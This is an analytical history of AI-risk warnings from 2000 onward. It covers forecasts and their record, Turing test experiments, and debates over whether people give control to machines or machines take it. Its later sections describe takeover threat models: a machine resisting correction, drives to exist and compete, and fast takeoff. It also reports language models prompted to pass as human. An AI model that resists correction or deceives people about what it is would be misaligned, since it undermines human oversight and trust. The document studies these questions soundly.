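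The convention is a worse precedent than Joy allowed. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for almost two decades after signing it, and there were no inspectors who might have caught the violation. Joy admitted that verification would be even harder for technologies that companies develop for profit. His proposal also gave sympathetic computer scientists very little to do except stop working, because there was no safer kind of research for them to take up.

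### The Stanford symposium

Joy repeated his case at Stanford University on 1 April 2000, at a symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The organiser was Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote the Pulitzer Prize-winning *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). The computing pioneer Doug Engelbart (2000) forwarded the announcement in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. It describes the scenarios in recent books by Kurzweil and Moravec as "surrealistic" but adds that the books are "not the works of crackpots". One question in it was whether our children or grandchildren will be the last generation to experience the human condition. Despite the date, "the question was serious", as the Wired editor Kevin Kelly, one of the panellists, wrote in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*.

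In 2000, Hofstadter worried about who would inherit the future, but he did not think the matter was urgent. The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, a report by a member of the audience, gives his question as "Who will be 'we' in '93?", meaning 2093. He later recalled in *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview with Amy Jo Kim, that he had seen no reason in principle why computers could not match people. But the computers he grew up with were so rigid that one typing error ruined a program, and he had expected computers to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind. The goal seemed so remote that he "wasn't worried about it".

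About 700 or 800 people came, and many had to watch from an overflow room. Moravec told them that the chance of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero", according to organism.earth's transcript of *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. He argued that a company that slightly improves one process takes business from its rivals, so any company that stopped would fall behind. He expected societies to develop defences against new dangers as bodies developed immune systems, partly by trial and error. This is a weak answer to Joy, who worried about accidents that no one would survive to learn from.

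Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, thought people should first find out whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders. According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, Joy asked him which side biological weapons favour, and Merkle admitted he wasn't sure. In a comment below the summary, an attendee recalls that Joy asked the audience the same question about nanotechnology. About half raised their hands for attackers and a third for defenders, but over two-thirds raised them when Merkle asked who wanted more study.

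Much of the argument was therefore about germs and nanomachines. Joy worried that computers would have no values to guide them, but neither report describes any discussion of what an intelligent machine would try to do. The most sceptical speaker was John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process resembling natural selection. He pointed out that software had improved far more slowly than computer chips. He also said that predictions thirty years ahead had always been wrong unless a strong theory supported them. Hofstadter admitted that he had invited no one who thought intelligent machines impossible.

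KurzweilAI's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) accused Joy of ignoring earlier work on these dangers and called relinquishment unrealistic. At Stanford, Kurzweil had read a mock press release in which Joy gave up developing software and hardware altogether, though before the end he conceded that some caution was probably wise.

### Lanier's answer: software breaks

Lanier disagreed with both Joy and Kurzweil. His *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) appeared first on Edge and then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier*, in Wired that December. In it he attacked "cybernetic totalism", his name for the beliefs that people are nothing more than patterns of information, that subjective experience is unimportant or does not exist, and that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity. Many who held these beliefs also expected computers to overwhelm humanity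 soon, perhaps around 2020. Lanier thought this prediction followed from the other beliefs, and he wondered whether Dennett, whom he counted among the totalists, had noticed a flaw that allowed him to avoid it.

Lanier proposed that the flaw was in treating real computers like the ideal ones in thought experiments. He expected the future to be "a planet of helpdesks", and joked that if robots ever set out to consume humanity, a Windows crash would probably save us. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files. His new one was far faster but took all night, because it held many more files and doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. Disk capacity had also grown faster than the speed of the connections used to read the disks. Large programs were brittle too, since every new piece had to fit with old code that nobody wanted to touch.

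This was a good description of software that people write by hand. Lanier also considered whether a neural network might improve simply by growing larger on faster chips, but said he saw no evidence that faster hardware could overcome these problems without new ideas. Researchers did need new ideas, but after 2012 larger networks and faster chips produced much of the progress he had doubted.

Lanier's argument about the Turing test has held up better. He argued that a computer can pass the test because it has become more intelligent or because the person judging it has become less so. His example was Americans who borrowed money they didn't need because a crude credit-rating program gave better scores to people with debts. They were making themselves stupid, he wrote, to make the software seem smart. Although he had argued with Dennett for years about consciousness, his point is very close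 to Dennett's warning.

### Asilomar and Cambridge

By 2009 the idea of an intelligence explosion was familiar enough that AI researchers responded to it as a profession. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers, which met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February, according to AAAI. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. In the interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the panel's chairs said their own situation was less urgent. The biologists had just suspended some experiments because their field was moving so fast, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress disappointing.

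The panel expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, but the interim report gives little of that explanation. Slow progress so far is a reason to expect the danger later, but not to rule it out. Some panellists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly and study how likely the different versions were. Panellists also generally supported more research on verifying how complex systems would behave. The panel was more specific about nearer dangers, discussing malicious software that learns about its victims and machines that imitate feelings they do not have.

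Three years later Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn launched the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Price was a philosopher there, Rees was the astronomer who had once put Vinge on the "visionary fringe", and Tallinn was an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype. Price and Tallinn had met in a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011. Tallinn told Price that in his more pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. The centre would also study biotechnology, nuclear war and climate change, but reporters called it the "Terminator centre". The BBC's headline in November 2012 was about the "risk of robot uprising wiping out human race".

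### April 2014 to January 2015

The second alarm came with the release of the film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer. On 19 April 2014, the Huffington Post published an article by Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the Independent ran a version on 1 May. The four wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history but might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They also complained that hardly anyone outside a few small institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

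Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014. On 2 August Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". In November he posted a comment on the Edge discussion of Lanier's talk, putting the risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most. The comment was soon deleted.

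On 2 December, a BBC interviewer asked Hawking about the future of AI while they were discussing his new communication software, which used a basic form of it. He answered that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster and humans, who evolve slowly, could not compete.

In January 2015 Edge published the answers to its annual question, "What do you think about machines that think?" More than 180 people replied, including Dennett with his essay on clueless machines. From 2 to 5 January the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark, Tallinn and others had founded the previous year, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who had been writing about the dangers. The meeting's open letter became public on 11 January, and on 15 January Musk promised the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial.

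### How conditions dropped out

Press coverage dropped the qualifications from some of these warnings. At MIT, Musk had said that if he "had to guess" our biggest existential threat, it was "probably" AI. The Guardian's headline had him saying that AI "is our biggest existential threat". Hawking and his co-authors had written that dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. Several websites reported that Hawking thought AI itself might be that mistake. A reader who saw only the headline would have thought he wanted people to stop building AI, when he and his co-authors had called for research on how to build it safely.

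Hawking and Musk were responsible as well as the journalists. Hawking left the "unless" in his article out of his BBC interview, where he said that slowly evolving humans "would be superseded". Musk chose the image of the demon himself. A qualification had also been lost in 2000, when the essay in which Joy called human extinction "a likely, or even possible" outcome was published under the title "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us".

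The open letter was much milder than the coverage suggested. It asked for research on making AI more useful as well as more capable, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The accompanying list of research topics included unemployment, the law on self-driving cars, and methods for proving that a program meets its specification. CNET's headline, however, was about experts protecting "mankind from machines".

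This mildness made the letter easy to sign. The early signatories included the founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought in January 2014, and both Horvitz and Bart Selman, the chairs of the sceptical panel of 2009. Horvitz and Selman could sign without having changed their minds about an intelligence explosion, because the letter recommended much the same research on verification as their panel had, and cited the panel as a forerunner. Joy had asked researchers to stop, whereas the letter proposed a new research topic, for which funding became available four days later.

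### Why the second alarm lasted

AI itself had changed. In 2012 a neural network won the main annual contest for recognising objects in photographs. With five guesses per picture, it was wrong about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for its best rival. Large companies began recruiting the people who could build such systems. In 2000 Joy could point only to projected computing power. Soon afterwards internet companies' share prices collapsed, which made predictions about technology less impressive, and then the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave the public a more immediate danger to think about.

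Hofstadter's case suggests how much the machines themselves mattered, because he had known the arguments since at least 2000 without being alarmed by them. He told Kim in 2023 that programs had begun to give him pause about twenty years earlier, and had then mastered chess, Go, translation and finally fluent conversation. He said that his "most core beliefs about the world" were collapsing and that he thought about it almost every day. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* (2023) notes that he had said similar things privately since at least 2014, even while he was publicly dismissing the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2014 he had told a room of Google engineers that he was terrified. His fear was therefore at least nine years old by the time of the interview, although the latest systems had clearly deepened it.

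By 2023, Hofstadter had changed his mind most about whether machines mean anything by their words. In the mid-1960s he had written a program that produced grammatical sentences by picking words at random. Some sounded sensible, but there was no meaning behind the words. He concluded that symbols acquire meaning when they consistently track things in the world over a long time. By that standard he felt he had to credit systems such as ChatGPT with some meaning, despite mistakes such as a "proof" that every number of the form $3n+1$ is odd (if $n$ is 1, the number is 4). He reasoned that if they have meaning, they have ideas, and if they have ideas, they are thinking and must be conscious to some degree.

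Searle would have rejected Hofstadter's first step, but Hofstadter's fear depends less on consciousness than on speed and knowledge. He said he might have accepted machines as humanity's successors if the change had taken hundreds of years, but it was happening in a few. He expected people to become as incomprehensibly inferior to the machines as cockroaches are to us, perhaps in five years or perhaps in twenty. He thought it conceivable that the machines would destroy humanity, but he did not know whether they would. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT 4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) placed him among the "AI doomers", who predict a bleak future, which again makes an uncertain view sound like a forecast. The article also quotes his worry that people would treat systems with no experience of anything except text as "perfectly reliable authorities", a fear closer to Dennett's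 than to Bostrom's.

Better machines help to explain why people listened in 2014, but not why this particular warning spread. The same results could just as easily have drawn attention to lost jobs or to Dennett's clueless systems. Famous endorsers explain part of the difference, since Hawking could make headlines around the world with a few sentences. But fame brings attention quickly and does little to keep it. Joy was famous in his own industry, had a cover story in its favourite magazine and drew an audience that filled two rooms at Stanford, yet interest in his warning faded.

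Institutions probably did more to make the second alarm last, because academics who win grants keep hiring students and publishing papers after reporters lose interest. In 2000 Joy hoped that the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists discuss arms control, would take up his concerns. Yudkowsky's institute was founded that year and still intended to build a superintelligence. By 2014 groups at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley were working on the problem, and the Future of Life Institute was able to open a grant competition within days of Musk's promise. Almost 300 teams applied, and on 1 July 2015 the institute announced about $7 million for 37 of them, including a grant for Bostrom to set up a research centre on AI policy.

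Bostrom's book cannot have started the alarm, because the Cambridge centre was nearly two years old when the book appeared and Hawking's article had come out three months earlier. But it did reach the people who had money. Musk was already worried about AI in June 2014, when he told an interviewer that he had invested in DeepMind partly to keep an eye on it, but his best-known warnings came after he had read Bostrom. Bostrom also broke the problem into parts that a researcher could work on one at a time, while Joy's essay had given its readers a mood and a list of dangers.

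### The founding of OpenAI

Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. On 25 May he told Musk by email that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI.

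Moravec had given Joy the same answer at Stanford but had not based a plan on it. Altman did so in June, when he proposed a laboratory that would aim to create the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". He and Musk announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. The announcement said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society if people built or used it incorrectly.

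These documents show that the warnings influenced at least two of the founders, but not that fear was the only motive. Musk distrusted Google, which had bought DeepMind against his wishes, and the researchers who joined may have cared more about the chance to work on general AI and publish the results. Altman's reasoning also overlooks that each laboratory that tries to get there first because it worries about its rivals adds another competitor. Joy would have recognised this problem from his account of the atomic bomb, which scientists began building for fear that Hitler would get one and kept building after Germany surrendered.

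Bostrom's ideas soon affected how OpenAI planned to operate. Its founders had promised to share their research widely, partly so that no single company would control the technology. In January 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, that if there was a very fast takeoff and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a great deal of hardware. He wrote that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open", and Musk agreed.

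## How soon and how fast: the early forecasts against what happened

When Sutskever advised OpenAI to become less open, he was thinking of a fast takeoff, in which AI moves quickly beyond human level. How fast that happens is a separate question from when AI reaches human level, and from whether people can build such a machine at all. Early forecasters often did not separate these questions. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. His first prediction could be right even if the second was wrong.

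### Dates from 1950 to 2010

In 1950 Turing forecast that by the end of the century an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of conversation, a figure Shieber cites. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* quotes his second forecast, that by then one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

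In 1999 Kurzweil expected AI to reach human level and pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $10,000 that a machine would pass the test by then. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the singularity would follow in 2045.

| Forecaster and work | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 paper on the imitation game | Questioners identify the machine no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes | About 2000 |
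| Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) | More likely than not, people build an ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 |
| Dennett, *Can Machines Think?* (1985) | A computer is unlikely to pass the unrestricted Turing test | Ever |
| Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) | A $10 million supercomputer matches the brain's computing power, and later a $1,000 personal computer does | Before 2010, and by 2030 |
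| Vinge, *Technological Singularity* (1993) | People have the means to create superhuman intelligence | By 2023; he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030 |
| Bostrom, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) | A supercomputer matches the brain; there is a case for expecting superintelligence | 2004 to 2024 for the hardware, 2033 for superintelligence |
| Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | A machine passes the Turing test | By 2029 |
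| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | The singularity | 2045 |
| Chalmers, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) | Human-level AI, then superintelligence some decades later, if nothing prevents it | Within centuries |

Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom wrote up to 34 years apart, but each predicted that advanced AI would arrive in 30 to 35 years. Müller and Bostrom (2016) remark in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. If the expected date keeps receding, forecasters are probably choosing a comfortable distance instead of estimating from evidence, although Bostrom at least explained how he reached his date.

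### Bostrom's estimate from the brain

Bostrom estimated how many operations the brain performs each second and then calculated when a supercomputer would match it. For his upper figure he assumed $10^{11}$ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second across each synapse, and 5 bits per signal:

$$10^{11} \times (5 \times 10^{3}) \times 10^{2} \times 5 = 2.5 \times 10^{17}$$

He put this at roughly $10^{17}$. His lower figure, $10^{14}$, came from Moravec. Moravec had worked out how much computing a robot needs to detect edges in an image, as the retina does, and scaled that up to the whole brain.

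The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations a second, so it needed about six doublings to reach the lower figure. Bostrom assumed that speed would double every 12 to 18 months, which gave a date between 2004 and 2008. The upper figure needed just over 17 doublings, which gave 2015 at the faster rate and 2024 at the slower one.

This part of the forecast came true. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second by October 2005, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku passed the upper figure in 2020. Moravec's forecast was, if anything, too cautious. In 1988 he thought ten trillion operations a second would match a brain, and in 2003 Virginia Tech built a machine that fast from 1,100 Apple computers for about $5 million.

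None of these machines was intelligent, because nobody knew what program to run on them. Bostrom made a "wild guess" that within fifteen years, by 2012, neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for engineers to copy them. He doubted that backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks, would be enough. This method works backwards from each error to adjust the connections that caused it. He wrote that it suited networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and that it needed someone to supply the right answers.

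The year 2012 did matter, but because of the method he had doubted. The network that won that year's image-recognition contest used backpropagation, as do today's much larger language models. A language model doesn't need people to label its examples, because it learns by predicting the next word in a text, and the text already contains that word.

Human-level AI required progress in both hardware and software, but forecasters had decades of data on hardware and almost none on software. Bostrom acknowledged the uncertainty in a 2008 postscript, explaining that he had only outlined a case for superintelligence by 2033 and thought that outcome less than 50 per cent likely.

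He also had a good answer to people who thought AI's past failures showed that it would never work. Researchers had worked for decades on computers about as powerful as an insect's brain. Computing became cheaper, but the amount they spent on a machine fell as quickly, from $10 million in the 1960s to $10,000 in the late 1980s. Their failures were therefore little guide to what much more powerful machines could do. The progress that followed once researchers had more computing power supports his argument.

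### What experts expected in 2012 and 2013

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people for their forecasts, and 170 (31 per cent) replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

The median respondent gave such a machine a 10 per cent chance of existing by 2022, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that a machine greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years, and a 75 per cent chance that it would follow within thirty. On average, respondents gave a 31 per cent probability to a bad or extremely bad long-run outcome for humanity, including 18 per cent for an existential catastrophe.

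These figures combine four very different groups:

| Group | Replies | Year with a 50 per cent chance (median) | Superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | Bad or extremely bad outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
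| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% |

People at the general-AI conferences made up a fifth of those invited but 42 per cent of those who replied. Weighting each group's answers by its share of the invitations would lower the estimated probability of a bad outcome from 31 to about 25 per cent. That correction still assumes that the people who replied were typical of their group. Dreyfus, who had given a keynote speech at the philosophy conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". When people like him don't reply, a survey will make human-level AI look nearer than it would if the whole field answered.

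To check for this, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and got three more answers. Those answers gave no sign that the others expected later dates, but three are too few to show much either way. The medians also leave out anyone who ticked "never". Twenty-eight people ticked it for the 90 per cent date, and including them would push that median later than 2075.

Respondents could also choose more than one research approach that might contribute most to such a machine. Cognitive science was the most popular choice, at 48 per cent. Neural networks got 40 per cent, faster hardware 37 and large datasets 36, but language models came from combining these three. Even eminent respondents who misjudged how AI would develop over the next decade had little basis for predicting when such a machine would arrive.

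The results of earlier polls depended heavily on who was asked. At a Dartmouth conference in 2006, 100 of 123 people said that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Three years later, Goertzel and two colleagues polled 21 people at a conference on general AI. The median date these enthusiasts gave for a machine to have an even chance of passing the Turing test was 2040, which was arguably still too late.

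### The Turing test of 2025

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported an experiment in which a questioner exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The participants, 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 games.

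Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, were told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Questioners chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. They chose LLaMa 56 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the models were given only some background about the game and told to convince the questioner that they were human, the rates fell to 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 per cent for LLaMa. Weizenbaum's ELIZA, included as a check, was chosen 23 per cent of the time.

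Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen added 396 fifteen-minute games to the version published in May 2026, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Questioners chose the newer GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

Turing's forecast therefore came true about 25 years late. Questioners identified GPT-4.5 correctly only 27 per cent of the time, far below his limit of 70 per cent. But his limit was generous enough that ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, nearly met it. The online participants identified ELIZA correctly about 73 per cent of the time, less than three percentage points above the limit.

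It is harder to decide whether Dennett was wrong. The questioners could raise any subject, unlike those in the restricted contest he had criticised. But in Firschein's summary of his view, the unrestricted test is strong "if well used", and most of these questioners did not use it well. Dennett had exposed CYRUS with one well-chosen question, while they made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent.

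Dennett's kind of question would not have helped the interrogators much, because language models can answer it. A witness's ignorance of something was one of the more reliable reasons for judging it human. A model now has to hide how much it knows, and playing a shy teenager presumably helps, much as playing a paranoid patient helped Colby's PARRY. Jones and Bergen reply that the model could not have won by tricks alone, since it had to seem more human than a real person. They also concede that the human witnesses might have matched it if they too had instructions to play a shy 19-year-old.

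In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the Turing test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" rather than intelligence. Dennett had assumed that a machine could not seem human without a vast range of knowledge and skill. Current models do have a wide range, but ELIZA has none, and casual questioners still judged it human 23 per cent of the time.

His prediction has failed for ordinary people in conversations of up to fifteen minutes. It might still hold for expert questioners with several hours and a reason to try hard, a test that Jones and Bergen suggest but did not run. Kurzweil's bet is closer to that test because it requires three judges to interview each candidate for two hours.

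### Do machines speed up their own development?

Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that can design a better machine. Skill at mathematics and programming is more relevant to that than the ability to pass for a teenager. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Six years earlier, language models had been unreliable at simple arithmetic.

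Most figures on how much AI research is done by AI come from companies that sell AI. In October 2024 Google's chief executive said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. That figure doesn't measure how much faster research goes, which also depends on the slower steps that Thorstad pointed to.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind described a more direct example, AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini language models to propose programs, tests the programs, and has the models write variations on the best. By the company's account, AlphaEvolve made one important part of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1 per cent. This was Good's loop on a small scale, since a model helped to train its successor. But if each round saved another 1 per cent, halving the training time would take 69 rounds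 ($0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$), and the easiest savings would probably run out long before that.

In early 2025 METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well and decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with the tools but believed afterwards that the tools had saved them about 20 per cent of their time. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date. But an AI company that asks its staff how much AI speeds up their work may still get an equally mistaken answer.

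These examples show that AI contributes to its own development, but not that the process sustains itself. It would do so only if each improvement led to the next at least as quickly without extra help. The clearest evidence would be progress that kept accelerating while the numbers of researchers and chips stayed the same. AI companies have been adding both quickly, so rapid progress alone cannot show how much of it is due to AI.

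### Which forecasts have held

Forecasts about hardware have been the most accurate. Moravec's and Bostrom's came true on time or early because they extended a trend that engineers were already measuring.

Forecasts about when human-level AI would arrive have a worse record. Good's date passed without anything like an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence. However, he wrote only that people would have the means to create it, which is hard to disprove, and his outer limit of 2030 has not passed. Musk's 2014 comment about something seriously dangerous within ten years was too vague to score.

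Dennett and the conference-goers of 2009 erred in the other direction, expecting a machine to take longer to pass an ordinary Turing test than it did. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 was closer than either of theirs, though by Jones and Bergen's standard a machine passed four years earlier, in 2025.

It is too early to judge the expert survey's forecast. Its median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence only a 10 per cent chance by 2022, so its absence that year is very weak evidence against the forecast. No machine can yet do most human professions, if only because many, such as nursing, cooking and electrical work, require manual work. Chalmers's forecast of "within centuries" cannot be proved wrong for a long time. He allowed about a century to simulate the brain's cells and their connections, another for the remaining structure and a third for the body and its surroundings, and he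 admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He chose such a long period because the gap between the AI of the time and human-level AI could cast doubt on forecasts of years or decades, but hardly on one of centuries.

Nobody has shown that human-level AI is impossible, and each test that a machine passes removes one reason for thinking so. Chalmers argued that people do not need to settle the question before preparing. He wrote that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having about a hundred people think hard about it. Good had made much the same case in 1970, when he wrote that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine would have enormous repercussions. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces the passage.

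The forecast of how fast AI will move beyond human level is the hardest to check, because it applies only once a machine reaches that level. Bostrom argued in 1998 that such a machine would soon surpass people even if nobody improved its software, because computers twice as fast would let it think twice as fast. At one doubling every 18 months, it would think about a thousand times as fast as a person after fifteen years. The argument assumes that human-level AI arrives as a single event, but machines passed people at chess in 1997 and at most school mathematics decades later, and they are still worse at plumbing. By the time a machine can do every human job, it may already be far better than people at most of them, including designing AI.

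## Is control handed to machines or taken by them?

Dennett feared that people would give control away to machines, while Bostrom feared that a machine would take it from them. Dennett drew this contrast in his 2015 essay for Edge, where he dismissed the idea of machines "usurping our role as captains of our destinies". The two dangers call for different responses. People who are giving control away can still stop, and honest labels or regular practice may help them. If a machine is going to take control, its makers have to get its goals right or confine it beforehand, because it may resist later correction.

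### Tools or colleagues

On 9 March 2019, Dennett and Chalmers argued about this before more than 1,200 people at Pioneer Works, an arts centre in Brooklyn. The literary agent John Brockman chaired the discussion and published the transcript as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019). Neither philosopher thought superintelligence was impossible. Dennett compared many imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible in principle but so expensive and foolish that nobody will ever build it.

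As in his 2019 essay, Dennett wanted "smart tools" and not "artificial colleagues". In the debate he stressed responsibility, because a colleague can share in a decision and answer for it. He asked the audience whether they would rather face a serious criminal charge before a jury, a judge or an AI. Chalmers said he would avoid a hungry judge just before lunch.

Dennett wanted all AI to work like Google Maps, which proposes a route and leaves the driver to follow it. Chalmers admired this vision but doubted that it was realistic. Tesla had already added a button that made the car follow the route itself on some roads, and Chalmers expected people to hand over control in the same way wherever speed is an advantage, including in finance, science and war. If a system finds a target in a tenth of a second and a soldier needs three seconds to approve it, the soldier causes nearly all the delay.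 An army may accept that delay in peacetime, but probably not in a war it could lose. Chalmers had once asked people at the West Point military academy whether the armed forces would want to prevent superintelligence. They said no, and he summed up their attitude as "better American superintelligence than Chinese superintelligence".

Dennett conceded that if such pressures made truly autonomous AI inevitable, "then we're in for a very bad future indeed", but he thought such AI was a long way off. He estimated that IBM's Watson amounted to less than one per cent of an intelligent, conscious AI, and said that turning it into an agent would take many person-centuries of work. His more immediate fear was that people would give machines "more autonomy than they can handle". His own argument about offers people can't refuse suggests that Chalmers was right about the incentives.

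Russell had sent in a question asking whether Dennett's division into tools and conscious entities left out a program that could pursue explicit goals in the real world with great skill without being conscious. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems might not be conscious "in any interesting way", but he then explained what consciousness requires and never said whether such a program would be a tool. Chalmers gave a more useful definition, calling a system autonomous if it has a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them. Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree and does not depend on consciousness.

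Dennett also argues, in Big Think's *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?*, that people can make extremely smart tools without dangerous motives such as "a drive to exist and to compete", because these drives do nothing important for a machine's competence. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that almost any goal can lead a machine to behave as if it had these drives. Researchers can now test who was right by giving a machine an ordinary task and watching whether it behaves this way.

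### Do doctors lose their skill?

Dennett's warning about lost skills can also be tested, and the best evidence comes from colonoscopy. The doctor steers a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

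In that study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced the software. They counted only colonoscopies done without it, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. If exposure to the software caused the whole difference, the doctors missed adenomas in about six of every hundred patients that they would have caught a few months earlier.

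It may have caused only part of the difference, or none of it. Given the statistical uncertainty alone, the fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so those examined without the software may have differed from earlier patients in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Detection rates may also vary with the season.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it doesn't require a laboratory test. The seven less experienced doctors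 found such a polyp in 31.9 per cent of patients at first, 39.5 per cent with the software and 36.3 per cent after losing it. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent.

These results are weaker evidence against deskilling than they look. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the software, so they had little reason to start relying on it. Their results are also compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one, to a rise of about two. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so improvement from a year or more of ordinary practice may have hidden some loss of skill. Two of them also performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

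Both studies could still be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on some patients while they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, citing an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on. A doctor who is used to waiting for the marker may search less carefully on a day without it, but become careful again once the marker is gone for good.

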